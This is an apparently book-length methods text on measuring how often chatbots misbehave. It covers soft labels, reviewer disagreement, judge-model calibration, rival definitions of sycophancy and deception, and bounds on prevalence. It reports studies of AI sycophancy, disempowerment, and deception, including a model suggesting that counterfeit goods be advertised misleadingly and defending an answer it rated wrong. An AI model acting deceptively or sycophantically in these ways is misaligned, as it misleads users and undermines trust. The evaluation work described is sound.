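Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI auditors did. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had 14 internists review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, but only 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable, so the cutoff alone made almost a fourfold difference. After adjusting for the variability and skew of the ratings, and for how long the patients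 were likely to have lived anyway, Hayward and Hofer estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5% of the patients another three months or more in good cognitive health. Part of that drop comes from the stricter survival criterion rather than the adjustment for reviewer variability.

### When a reviewer would accept either answer

So far each reviewer has had to answer yes or no. A reviewer who reads the chatbot's praise of a decent poem may think both answers are reasonable but must still choose one. The soft label then depends partly on how such reviewers choose.

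Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare these forced choices with response sets, for which a reviewer marks every answer that could reasonably apply. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), describes how the two are related:

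forced-choice shares = F × (E × θ)

Here θ is the mix of response sets that reviewers would give if they all read carefully. E contains the probabilities of errors, such as overlooking one of the reasonable answers, and F contains the probabilities of choosing each answer from a given response set.

Suppose that, on a careful reading, 20% of reviewers would accept only yes for the poem, 50% only no, and 30% either answer. Half of all reviewers would therefore accept yes. If a tenth of those who would accept either answer overlook the case for yes and record only no, the shares become 20% only yes, 53% only no and 27% either. If that 27% must choose one answer and pick yes a third of the time, the vote is 29% yes and 71% no.

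An auditor who sees only the final vote can't tell which mix of response sets produced it. A panel in which 29% accept only yes and 71% accept only no would give the same result. More forced-choice votes won't help, because infinitely many mixes fit the same shares.

The missing information can be expressed as a single number, β, the chance that a reviewer who chose no would also have accepted yes. If everyone who chose yes accepts yes, then

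share who would accept yes = p + β × (1 − p)

where p is the share who chose yes. In the invented audit, a conversation with two yes votes has p = 0.4. Its acceptance share reaches one half once β is at least one sixth. If β goes from 10% to 20%, all 150 of these conversations cross the cutoff and the threshold prevalence doubles from 1.5% to 3.0%, with every recorded vote unchanged.

A soft label can be either the share of reviewers who chose "yes, this is sycophantic" or the share who would accept that answer. A majority is easier to reach with the second measure, so an auditor who collects response sets should say which one the published figure uses.

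Guerdan and colleagues used a single β for all the items in a rating task, an assumption that would badly mislead an auditor of rare behavior. If β were 10% for every conversation in the invented audit, the average acceptance share would be 12.3%, and 9.3 points of that would come from the 9,300 conversations in which nobody saw a problem. Yet hardly any reviewer would accept "sycophantic" as a description of a plain recipe. It would be safer to estimate β separately for conversations with no, one or two yes votes, by collecting response sets for a sample of each.

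#### Choosing a judge model

Guerdan and colleagues used response sets mainly to test whether auditors choose the right judge model. Auditors usually collect forced-choice labels from people and pick the judge that agrees most with those labels. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, this procedure selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets. The tasks covered properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Performance meant matching either people's decisions about which outputs to block or their estimate of how common a property was.

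The judges failed partly because they broke ties differently. For the fluency of news summaries, the earlier version reports values of β from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the judge. A judge can agree well with people's forced choices because it breaks ties as they do, yet differ greatly from them on which answers are reasonable. In the same task, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error.

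The 31% is a worst case. The researchers had people's forced choices for these tasks but not their response sets, so they reconstructed what people might have accepted by trying the range of β values they had measured in the judges. The results therefore show how badly the usual procedure can fail if people break ties in one of those ways. How often it fails that badly depends on people's actual β, which would have to be measured with new human ratings.

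The toxicity task also used comments that had divided earlier raters. This is sensible for studying disagreement, but a random sample of chatbot conversations would contain far more easy cases. The same caution applies to the paper's simulations, in which even frequent reviewer errors had little effect on estimated prevalence unless they favored one answer. Errors in the two directions could cancel out because the simulated items were mostly contested, but they can't in an audit where 93% of conversations draw no objection.

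The first recommendation is to try to remove the ambiguity from the form, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to choose it whenever both yes and no seem reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on a form without it. Where that isn't possible, reviewers should give response sets. If an auditor already has a large set of forced choices, asking reviewers for both a forced choice and a response set on a small subset of items is enough to estimate β and correct the rest.

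If reviewers can answer "maybe", the auditor still has to decide whether a "maybe" counts as sycophantic. But readers can see that decision and recalculate the rate with the maybes counted the other way.

### Can a judge model supply the soft labels?

Human votes are expensive, but a judge model can score every conversation between 0 and 1. An auditor can ask the judge the same question ten times and record the share of yes answers, or use the probability the judge assigns to "yes". Neither score is necessarily equal to p_i.

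Both numbers describe how much one judge varies, while a soft label describes how much people differ. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judge models often give the same text different scores from one run to the next, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. Averaging many runs gives a steadier number, but it still reflects a single judge's tendency and doesn't show how reviewers differ from one another.

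The soft-label prevalence also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For a yes-or-no question, doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds. A judge with a 2% chance of answering yes (odds of 1 to 49) would have a 12.5% chance at twice the temperature (odds of 1 to 7) and a 0.04% chance at half of it. If the judge had that 2% chance of answering yes for each of the 9,300 conversations that no reviewer objected to, those conversations would add 1.9 points to the prevalence. They would add 11.6 points at twice the temperature and almost nothing at half, even though nobody's opinion of them had changed.

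#### Correlation and calibration

UPHELD has five separate human verdicts on each turn, so researchers can use it to compare judges with people. In a pilot, Subasic and colleagues asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable, but the annotators struggled to choose when both made sense. In the final form, they therefore had annotators answer yes or no for each reply, and the share of yes answers can serve as a soft label.

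Scores from single judge models did not track the human labels reliably. Combining several judges with other automatic measures, and fitting the combination to the human data, improved the correlation by about 30%. This helps with ranking replies from better to worse, but a prevalence estimate also needs scores of the right size. If a judge's score were always half the human soft label, the correlation would be perfect, yet the estimate for the invented audit would be 1.25% instead of 2.5%.

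Prevalence estimates depend on the judge's calibration. A judge's scores are calibrated if reviewers vote yes on 40% of the conversations it scores at 0.4, and likewise for every other score. Auditors often test calibration against majority labels, which gives the wrong answer when labels are disputed. In the invented audit, all 150 conversations with two yes votes have the majority label "no", and all 80 with three have the majority label "yes". If a judge reproduced the soft labels perfectly, its scores would seem much too high for the first group and too low for the second. Adjusting them to fit the majority labels would change 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1, lowering the estimated prevalence from 2.5% to 1.5%.

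Testing against individual votes avoids this. In the first group, 40% of the votes are yes, as the judge predicted. One vote per conversation is enough for this test, as long as the reviewer for each conversation is chosen at random.

Even a calibrated judge may be unable to tell contested conversations from clear ones. A judge that gave every conversation a score of 0.025 would be perfectly calibrated for the audit and would get the mean exactly right. But its scores would put no conversation near a majority, so the threshold prevalence at one half would be zero. Before using judge scores for the distribution, an auditor should compare the whole vote table with the one the judge's scores imply. The result applies only to the reviewers and conversations compared, since a judge calibrated to freelance annotators on travel planning may be poorly calibrated to clinicians on suicide risk.

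### Combining a few human votes with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method published in 2023, uses a judge model without trusting its labels to be correct. The judge labels every conversation, people label a random sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

estimate = average judge label on all conversations + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

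Like Rogan and Gladen's correction, the method removes the judge's errors on average, but the result still depends on the human labels. If each sampled conversation gets one vote from a randomly chosen reviewer, the expected human label is p_i and the method estimates soft-label prevalence, which is 2.5% in the invented audit. If the human label is the majority vote of all five reviewers, the method estimates 1.5%. If one person labels the whole sample, it estimates that person's rate, which could be anywhere from 1% to 5% in the example above.

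Auditors can therefore use the method for disputed labels, provided they know which of these quantities they are estimating. Guerdan and colleagues warn that the method usually treats a single human rating per item as correct, so any distortion from forced choices carries over into the result.

For example, an auditor checking the judge that flags 2% of the 10,000 conversations might sample 1,000 of them and get one random vote on each. Suppose reviewers vote yes on 25 and the judge flags 20, with 12 in both groups. The difference of 5 in 1,000 is a correction of 0.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 2% to 2.5%. The 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way.

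The 25 human votes alone would also have given 2.5%, with an interval of about 1.0 points either way, so the judge has added very little. A better judge would help more, but even one that predicted every soft label exactly would narrow the interval only to about 0.7 points either way. This limit exists because nobody can predict how one random reviewer will vote on a conversation that splits the panel.

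With a budget of 1,000 votes, the auditor can collect either one vote on each of 1,000 conversations or five votes on each of 200. Spreading the votes over more conversations estimates the mean more precisely. Without a judge, the interval is about 1.0 points either way with 1,000 conversations and about 1.5 points with 200. But one vote per conversation can't show how divided the reviewers are, since the vote table in the audit and the 250 unanimous cases would both yield about 25 yes votes in 1,000.

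A second vote on just those 25 conversations would usually distinguish the two. A second reviewer would confirm about 9 of the 25 in the audit, but all 25 if the cases were unanimous.

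## Recounting the same conversations under different definitions

Soft labels show how many reviewers would apply a label but not what each reviewer means by it. When two of five reviewers call a reply sycophantic, they may be using a definition that the other three reject. An auditor who suspects this can write down the competing definitions, apply each one to the same conversations and publish the rate under each.

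### How a recount works

The auditor starts by listing the definitions and giving a reason for each, ideally by naming someone who would use the count. A person who worries that chatbots make people overconfident about their work would count undeserved praise. A couples therapist might care more about replies that accept one partner's account without question. The auditor should finish the list before anyone labels a conversation, because someone who already knows the rates can easily think of a reason to drop the definition that makes the model look worst.

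Each definition needs its own rubric, and the same reviewers or judge model should apply every rubric to the same sample. The unit, the denominator and the rule for combining votes should also stay the same. Otherwise, a gap between two rates could come from a change in any of these rather than from the definitions.

Asking reviewers about features of a reply often takes less work than asking about whole definitions, because one reading can be used for every definition that includes those features. Reviewers answer a few narrow questions, such as whether the reply praised the work more than it deserved and whether it questioned the user's account, and the auditor combines the answers afterwards. However, a reviewer who has just said yes to one question may be more likely to say yes to the next, which would exaggerate how often the features occur together. Giving the questions to different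 reviewers, or to a judge model in separate requests, avoids this.

Finally, the auditor publishes all the rates along with their overlap, the number of conversations that meet each combination of definitions.

### Undeserved praise and unchallenged accounts

Suppose the auditor goes back to the 10,000 conversations with two rubrics for sycophancy. Definition A counts praise beyond merit. Definition B counts replies that leave a one-sided account unchallenged. The results are:

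| | Meets B | Does not meet B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Does not meet A | 190 | 9,710 | 9,900 |
| Total | 230 | 9,770 | 10,000 |

The sycophancy rate is 1.0% under definition A and 2.3% under definition B. Sampling error is 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for each rate, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

From the two rates alone, the number of conversations meeting at least one definition could be anywhere from 230 to 330, depending on the overlap. The table shows that it is 290. If the developer fixed all 100 replies that meet A, the rate under B would fall only from 2.3% to 1.9%, because 190 of the 230 conversations with unchallenged accounts contain no undeserved praise. But the two behaviors tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, we would expect about 2 conversations to meet both definitions instead of 40.

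Rival definitions can also explain why a rate changes with the panel. Suppose five reviewers never make mistakes, but three use A and two use B. Their majority vote gives 1.0%. Replacing one of the three with a reviewer who uses B raises it to 2.3%. The soft-label prevalence moves much less, from 1.5% to 1.8%, but readers can't tell from either figure that the panel used two definitions.

### Nested and crossing definitions

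Two definitions are nested if every conversation that meets the stricter one also meets the looser one, as with "severe" and "at least mild". Two definitions cross if some conversations meet only the first and others meet only the second, as with A and B.

When definitions are nested, their rates are enough to work out the overlap. If 0.1% of conversations are severe and 2% are at least mild, one in twenty of the "at least mild" conversations is severe. Rates reveal little about the overlap when definitions cross, because two definitions could each give 2% without sharing a single conversation. People who disagree about nested definitions disagree about where to draw a line, so a reader can choose a cutoff. Disputes over crossing definitions are about what to look for, and ordering the definitions from lenient to strict can't settle them.

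Epidemiologists have faced this problem too. In 1997, Timo Erkinjuntti and colleagues applied six standard sets of criteria for dementia to the same group of older Canadians. The most inclusive set gave almost ten times the prevalence of the strictest. Most of the people who met the strictest set also did not meet at least one of the others.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Psychologists have a general method for recounts of this kind, called multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). It repeats a calculation under every reasonable combination of choices to show how fragile the result is and which choices it depends on.

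Their example was a published claim that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depends on whether they are single or in a relationship. The original researchers counted women who answered "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. They could just as reasonably have counted these women as being in a relationship, or left them out. They also had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and papers by the same group had used five different rules.

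Steegen and colleagues listed five such choices, with two to five options each. For the first of the original studies, with 275 women, these gave 180 combinations, 120 of which were consistent. The original analysis had found a significant effect (p = 0.012). Only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a p-value below 0.05, although all of them used the same answers from the same women.

A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues published in 2020, displays such results in order of size, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each one. With misbehavior rates, a reader could see whether, for example, all the high figures come from definitions that count unchallenged accounts. The method can also produce a p-value for the whole curve, but an auditor has little need for one because the audit isn't testing whether the rate is zero.

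### Severity levels in Anthropic's disempowerment study

In January 2026, Anthropic published rates of disempowerment potential under three nested definitions. Disempowerment potential is the company's term for the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs (reality distortion), value judgments that aren't really their own (value judgment distortion), or actions that don't fit their values (action distortion). *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The sample was 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

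Anthropic gives a separate rate for each level, such as about 1 in 60 for mild reality distortion, 1 in 245 for moderate and 1 in 1,300 for severe. Adding the levels gives approximate rates for three cutoffs:

| | Severe | At least moderate | At least mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.08% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Value judgment distortion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Action distortion | 0.02% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

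The cutoff changes the ranking of the problems as well as their rates. Action distortion is the rarest problem if only severe cases count, but the most common at either looser cutoff. Its rate is about 180 times as high at the loosest cutoff as at the strictest, compared with about 28 times for reality distortion.

This is partly because "severe" has a different threshold on each scale. A conversation counts as severe reality distortion if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Severe action distortion requires the user to hand over many decisions across several areas of life, which a single conversation seldom shows. The severe rates therefore don't establish that distorted beliefs are a bigger problem than distorted actions.

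Lowering the cutoff does not always change the rate this much. The study also measured authority projection, in which people treat Claude as a mentor, a parent or a god. About 1 in 3,800 conversations were severe and only about 1 in 8,500 were moderate, so including the moderate ones raises the rate from 0.03% to 0.04%.

Sharma and colleagues also counted conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, for example when someone sent a message Claude had written and came back to say they regretted it. They found such signs of action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, almost exactly the rate for severe potential. But the two counts could cover largely different conversations, because someone can regret one message to an ex-partner without having handed over decisions across their life, and someone who has handed over those decisions may never come back to express regret.

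To check the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on the study's seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of these 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. One-level errors matter for a strict cutoff because the level below it is much more common. If the model rated 5% of moderate reality distortion as severe, those cases would make up about a quarter of the published severe rate. The check can't show how often this happened in ordinary use, because Sharma and colleagues drew the 50 conversations from user feedback and deliberately oversampled severe ones. It also can't show whether people agree on the levels, because only one person labeled the conversations.

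The published figures probably understate the gap between the severe and "at least mild" rates. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. In a test on 5,000 conversations, this screen removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential and a larger share of those with mild potential.

### Sycophancy with and without a right answer

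Definitions of sycophancy mostly cross. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, tried to find out what people perceive as sycophantic by having 877 participants rate chatbots in written conversations. They began with 30 statements on nine themes and kept the eight that worked best statistically. These form three groups:

- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, didn't disagree and didn't question the user's assumptions.
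- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement: it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to take part.

The correlations between the three groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so a chatbot can score high on one and low on another. The link between agreement and flattery may be even weaker in ordinary use, because the study that established the scale used chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user, which would make agreement and flattery occur together.

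The scale omits some defensible definitions. Several of the dictionaries that Rehani and colleagues consulted define sycophancy as insincere praise, but the researchers dropped statements about sincerity from the scale because they caused statistical problems. The scale also builds on a 2025 framework by Cheng and colleagues that counts hedging and avoiding direct recommendations as sycophantic. A cool, evasive reply could therefore count as sycophantic under that framework but score low on all three parts of the scale.

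The eight statements deliberately leave out whether the user was right, because the scale is meant for conversations about relationships and moral dilemmas, where there is no answer key to check against. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Its judge model first gives the claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid or contested, and then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. This produces a score for agreement and a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement.

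Bhattacharjee and colleagues used both measures to test the common theory that chatbots become sycophantic because people prefer sycophantic replies. They analyzed three public data sets in which people had chosen between replies. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid raters, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

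The evidence for the theory is weaker under the stricter definition. Preferred replies were only slightly more likely to show inappropriate agreement in the first two data sets, and about equally likely in the third. This may be partly because a yes-or-no flag misses small differences that a seven-step scale picks up. But the gaps in plain agreement were also often largest where the user was right, and preferring agreement in those cases is not evidence of a preference for sycophancy.

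The stricter definition requires somebody to decide whether the user was right, which a reviewer can't know when a man describes a fight with his partner. The judge matched the majority of three human labels on 275 of 299 test items, but those three people had discussed their conflicting labels first. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on items where careful reviewers would stay divided.

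The wording of a rubric can also change the model if a developer trains the model on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards from a judge whose rubric either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Stressing them led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. A recount avoids this complication because the replies stay the same.

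### Four judges with one rubric for deception

Counts of deception can differ even when every judge has the same rubric. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Nano to judge whether responses from several models were deceptive. To test its judgments, the study had three other models judge 600 of the responses, half of which GPT-5-Nano had flagged, using identical instructions. GPT-5-Nano agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 81.7% of them, with GPT-5.6 Luna on 80.2% and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 69.5%.

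These percentages don't show whether some judges flag more than others, but the paper also gives an F1 score for each pair. For deceptive responses, this is twice the number of shared flags divided by the two judges' total flags. It follows that

total flags of both judges = number of disagreements / (1 − F1)

GPT-5-Nano and Gemini disagreed on 30.5% of the 600 responses, or 183, and their F1 score was 0.594. Together they therefore made about 451 flags (183 / 0.406). GPT-5-Nano accounts for 300 of these, which leaves about 151 for Gemini. The same calculation for the other judges gives:

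| Judge | Responses flagged | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 300 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 281 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 271 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 151 | 25% |

The 50% reflects how the researchers built the sample and isn't a deception rate. Gemini flagged about half as many responses as the other judges. Claude Sonnet 5 also flagged nearly all of those responses (about 148 of 151), so Gemini's definition was in effect a narrower version of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged similar numbers of responses but disagreed on about 110, and each flagged many that the other didn't.

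Gemini may have missed real cases, or it may have required more evidence. The several-page rubric lists ten innocent explanations to rule out. Under it, the judge should flag a response only if the evidence "clearly supports" an attempt to mislead, but the rubric can't specify how clear the evidence must be. Asad and colleagues point out that no true label exists for these responses.

Two examples show that changing the definition of deception can remove some flagged responses from the count and add some unflagged ones. In the first, the model Qwen3-32B has to advertise counterfeit luxury goods. It suggests describing their luxurious look without naming any brand, so that customers assume they are genuine. GPT-5-Nano flagged this, but a definition that counts only false statements would leave it out. In the second, the same model is told to give a wrong answer and make it appear honest. Asked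 which of two emergency patients to treat, it argues for saving a famous scientist over a criminal, while rating its answer as almost certainly incorrect. GPT-5-Nano treated this as an openly argued ethical position and didn't flag it. A definition based on sincerity would count it, because the model defended an answer that it rated as wrong.

Asad and colleagues also compared GPT-5-Nano with student volunteers and got an F1 score of 0.92 for deceptive responses. The students had to call a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, without inferring intent, whereas the judges' rubric requires evidence of a deliberate attempt. The researchers excluded items that students marked "Unclear", leaving 231. The high score therefore shows that the two definitions mostly coincide on cases that people found clear. A recount would probably have shown the largest difference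 on the excluded items.

### When the choice of labels changes the conclusion

Other fields have tested how much such choices can change a study's findings, as well as its rates. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeats published work in computational social science with different tools. In one case, switching language models changed the estimates, so researchers can't treat the models as interchangeable. Some models also ignored the required answer format. An auditor who records unreadable answers as "not sycophantic" will lower the measured rate of sycophancy without noticing.

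*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports 3,072 versions of one study of trends in software projects. In about a third of them, at least one of the original trends reversed. In another third, at least one of the four statistical models could not be fitted. Some trends, such as those in the number of comments, rarely reversed. A conclusion that combined all four outcomes was more fragile, because any one of them could overturn it. An auditor who calls a model "safer overall" based on four misbehavior rates faces the same problem.

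AI agents can now run such analyses, and their choices vary too. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents built on different models and given different methodological outlooks reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

### Who chooses, and how to read the list

A recount will not persuade people who disagree about which definitions belong in it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe such a dispute about teenagers. One team ran a specification curve analysis on three data sets and concluded that digital technology has at most a small association with well-being. Another team doubted some of the first team's choices, ran its own analysis on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being.

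An auditor can't rule out such disputes but can make them more specific. Steegen and colleagues took their alternatives from the original researchers' own papers where possible, so those researchers would have trouble calling them unreasonable. An auditor could likewise take definitions from published work by several groups and let the developer's critics nominate one. The auditor can also list the rejected definitions and explain why they were rejected. Critics can then argue about a particular choice, such as whether requested tarot readings should count, instead of voicing a general suspicion that the auditor chose a convenient rubric.

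Counting how many definitions give a similar rate can also mislead readers. Suppose the auditor adds two slight rewordings of definition A, which give 0.9% and 1.1%. Three of the four definitions now put the rate near 1%, but they are almost the same definition, so their agreement is no evidence against the 2.3% from B. Rohrer and colleagues cite work that calls this mistake the "illusion of probability". The alternative is to treat every result as possible, however few definitions produce it. That only makes sense for a reader who accepts every definition, and someone who thinks B has nothing to do with sycophancy can reasonably ignore its 2.3%.

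A more basic problem arises if the definitions are meant for different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse analysis in which results varied enormously. Once a critic settled on one precise question, many of the variants no longer made sense, and those variants had produced much of the variation. The same could be true of A and B. If everyone agrees that undeserved praise and unchallenged accounts are separate behaviors, the auditor should publish a rate for each under its own name, and the dispute about the word "sycophancy" hardly matters. A recount is more useful when people want to answer the same question, such as whether a chatbot puts pleasing its users ahead of helping them, but disagree about which replies show it.

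Finally, a long list of definitions can hide a bad result. A developer whose model does poorly under one definition could add 29 others under which it does well. AI makes this easy, and *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many poorly justified alternatives can obscure real effects, and that researchers could have AI generate many results and pick the ones they like. Fixing the list in advance prevents developers from choosing definitions after seeing the results, but they can still pad the list beforehand. The overlap between definitions exposes near-duplicates. If a reworded version of A flags 95 of the 100 conversations that A flags and few others, the auditor can drop it and lose almost nothing. Requiring a named use for each definition would remove more, and a rate of 2.3% is much harder to overlook in a list of four than in a list of thirty.

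## Reporting a range, and what its ends mean

An auditor who has counted the same conversations under two definitions might publish the two rates as a range, "1.0% to 2.3%". Many readers would mistake this for a confidence interval. The same counts also give a wider range, 0.4% to 2.9%, which would be written the same way.

### Three ranges from the same counts

In the recount, 100 of the 10,000 conversations contained undeserved praise (definition A), 230 contained a one-sided account that the chatbot did not challenge (definition B), and 40 contained both.

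| Range | In the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for A | 0.8% to 1.2% | What share of all the chatbot's conversations, including those outside the sample, meet A? |
| Definitional range | 1.0% to 2.3% | What rates would people get if each applied one definition throughout? |
| Case-by-case bounds | 0.4% to 2.9% | What share counts under both definitions, and what share under at least one? |

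The case-by-case bounds come from the overlap between the two definitions. The lower bound is the 40 conversations that meet both definitions, or 0.4%, which supporters of A and B would all count. The upper bound adds the 250 that meet exactly one, for a total of 290, or 2.9%.

A reviewer who applies A or B consistently would not report 0.4% or 2.9%. Those are the limits for a reviewer who might switch between definitions, for example by looking for undeserved praise when a user shares a poem and for unchallenged accounts when a user describes a fight. Depending on how the reviewer switches, the rate could fall anywhere between those limits. The definitional range, 1.0% to 2.3%, is different because no listed definition gives a rate between its ends, such as 1.6%. With only two definitions, "1.0% or 2.3%" would be more accurate than a range.

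The two ranges are identical for nested definitions, but the bounds are wider for crossing definitions. Adding a definition can widen the bounds further, even if its own rate falls within the definitional range. Suppose a third definition flags 150 conversations, including only 10 of the 40 that meet both A and B, and 50 that meet neither. The definitional range stays at 1.0% to 2.3%, but the bounds become 0.1% to 3.4%.

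### Adding sampling error

Both ends of the range are estimated from a sample, so each has a sampling error, about 0.1 percentage points at the lower end and 0.3 at the upper. Allowing for these errors widens the range to roughly 0.3% to 3.2%.

If the auditor labeled a million conversations instead of 10,000, the sampling error would shrink to a tenth and the interval would be about 0.39% to 2.93%. Labeling more conversations couldn't narrow it much further, because 2.5% of conversations meet only one of the definitions, whatever the sample size.

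How far the interval should extend past each end depends on what it has to cover. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish between covering the whole range 95% of the time and covering the one true value inside it 95% of the time. Covering the true value is easier, because if it is near the top of the range, the interval will realistically miss it only if the upper estimate is too low. The full 5% risk of error can therefore go to that end. Nobody knows which end the true value is near, so the interval extends 1.645 standard errors past both, instead of the usual 1.96. As the range becomes so narrow that the true value is close to both ends, the multiplier rises gradually to 1.96.

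*Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls this interval a standard tool, but it only makes sense if there is one true value. If an auditor checking whether a coding agent ran its tests has lost some of the logs, there is still one true value, because each lost log either contained a test run or didn't. For a label like "sycophantic", there may be no single true value, and then the interval should cover the whole range. In the example, the two intervals are the same to one decimal place (0.30% to 3.18% for the true value, 0.28% to 3.23% for the whole range).

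The two goals are easy to confuse. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives Imbens and Manski's formula but describes the interval as containing the whole range at the stated confidence level. A nominal 95% interval that extends 1.645 standard errors past each end of the estimated range would contain the whole range only about 90% of the time.

### What the data and stated assumptions imply

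Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. The economist Charles Manski has worked on such problems since the late 1980s. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends starting with assumptions that nearly everyone finds credible, reporting the range they imply, and then showing how stronger assumptions narrow it. He warns that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

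His simplest case is a survey in which some people didn't answer. An auditor can treat the 250 disputed conversations like missing answers:

rate = (undisputed cases / all conversations) + (share disputed × share of the disputed that count)

The first term is 0.4% and the share disputed is 2.5%. The data don't reveal what share of the disputed conversations count, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, which gives 0.4% to 2.9%. Each further assumption about those conversations narrows the result:

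| Assumptions | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None about the disputed conversations | 0.4% to 2.9% |
| Undeserved praise always counts | 1.0% to 2.9% |
| Also, at most half of the other 190 count | 1.0% to 1.95% |
| Also, none of the other 190 count | 1.0% |

An auditor might be able to support the third row with evidence, for instance if earlier chats showed that in at least half of the 190 cases the user had already given the other person's side. The last row simply adopts definition A. A reader who rejects an assumption can go back up the table to the nearest row they accept.

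Some studies drop unclear items and assume, without saying so, that those items resemble the rest. Leaving out the 250 disputed conversations gives 40 out of 9,750, or 0.41%. That is the rate for all conversations only if the disputed ones are sycophantic at the same rate, about 1 in 244. But each disputed conversation already meets one of the two definitions. Manski criticizes the same assumption in surveys, where researchers often suppose that people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

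Bounds can also account for a judge model's errors. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without assumptions about accuracy, judge labels are compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%, because the flags could be unrelated to the behavior even if several judges agree. Assuming that true cases draw at least as many flags as other cases doesn't narrow this range, since the numbers could still be equal.

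Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity, taken from separate hand-labeled data, do narrow the range:

lowest prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / specificity

highest prevalence = flag rate / sensitivity

If the judge that flagged 2% of conversations has a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 99%, the prevalence is between 1.0% and 2.5%. The earlier correction gave 1.3% because it treated the same two numbers as exact. In an example with three models labeling toxic text, Chen and colleagues roughly halved the width of the range by using each model's own accuracy instead of a simple vote count. All these results assume that every item has a true label.

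Combining ranges from several sources can give a narrower range, but only if they all describe the same quantity. In one of Manski's examples, data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If all three groups have the same chance, it must lie between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. The confidence intervals for A (0.8% to 1.2%) and B (2.0% to 2.6%) don't overlap, but both can be right because A and B measure different things.

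Reporting only the bounds can also hide useful information, an objection Imbens raised in *Instrumental Variables* (2014). Two data sets can give the same bounds even though one supports a firmer conclusion. If A had flagged only 40 conversations, all of them among 290 flagged by B, the case-by-case bounds would still be 0.4% to 2.9%, but the rates under the two definitions would be 0.4% and 2.9% instead of 1.0% and 2.3%. Publishing the rate under each definition along with the bounds shows this difference.

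### When the auditor doesn't know which items are disputed

The task-indeterminacy framework that Guerdan and colleagues published in 2024 provides intervals for a model's accuracy when the auditor has only partial knowledge of the disputed items. Any answer in an item's response set counts as correct. The framework's prevalence bound requires only the share of items with more than one correct answer, which the auditor can estimate from a random sample. Its partition bound also requires knowing which items those are, for example by treating every item below some level of reviewer agreement as disputed. In a simulation, the partition bound was much narrower.

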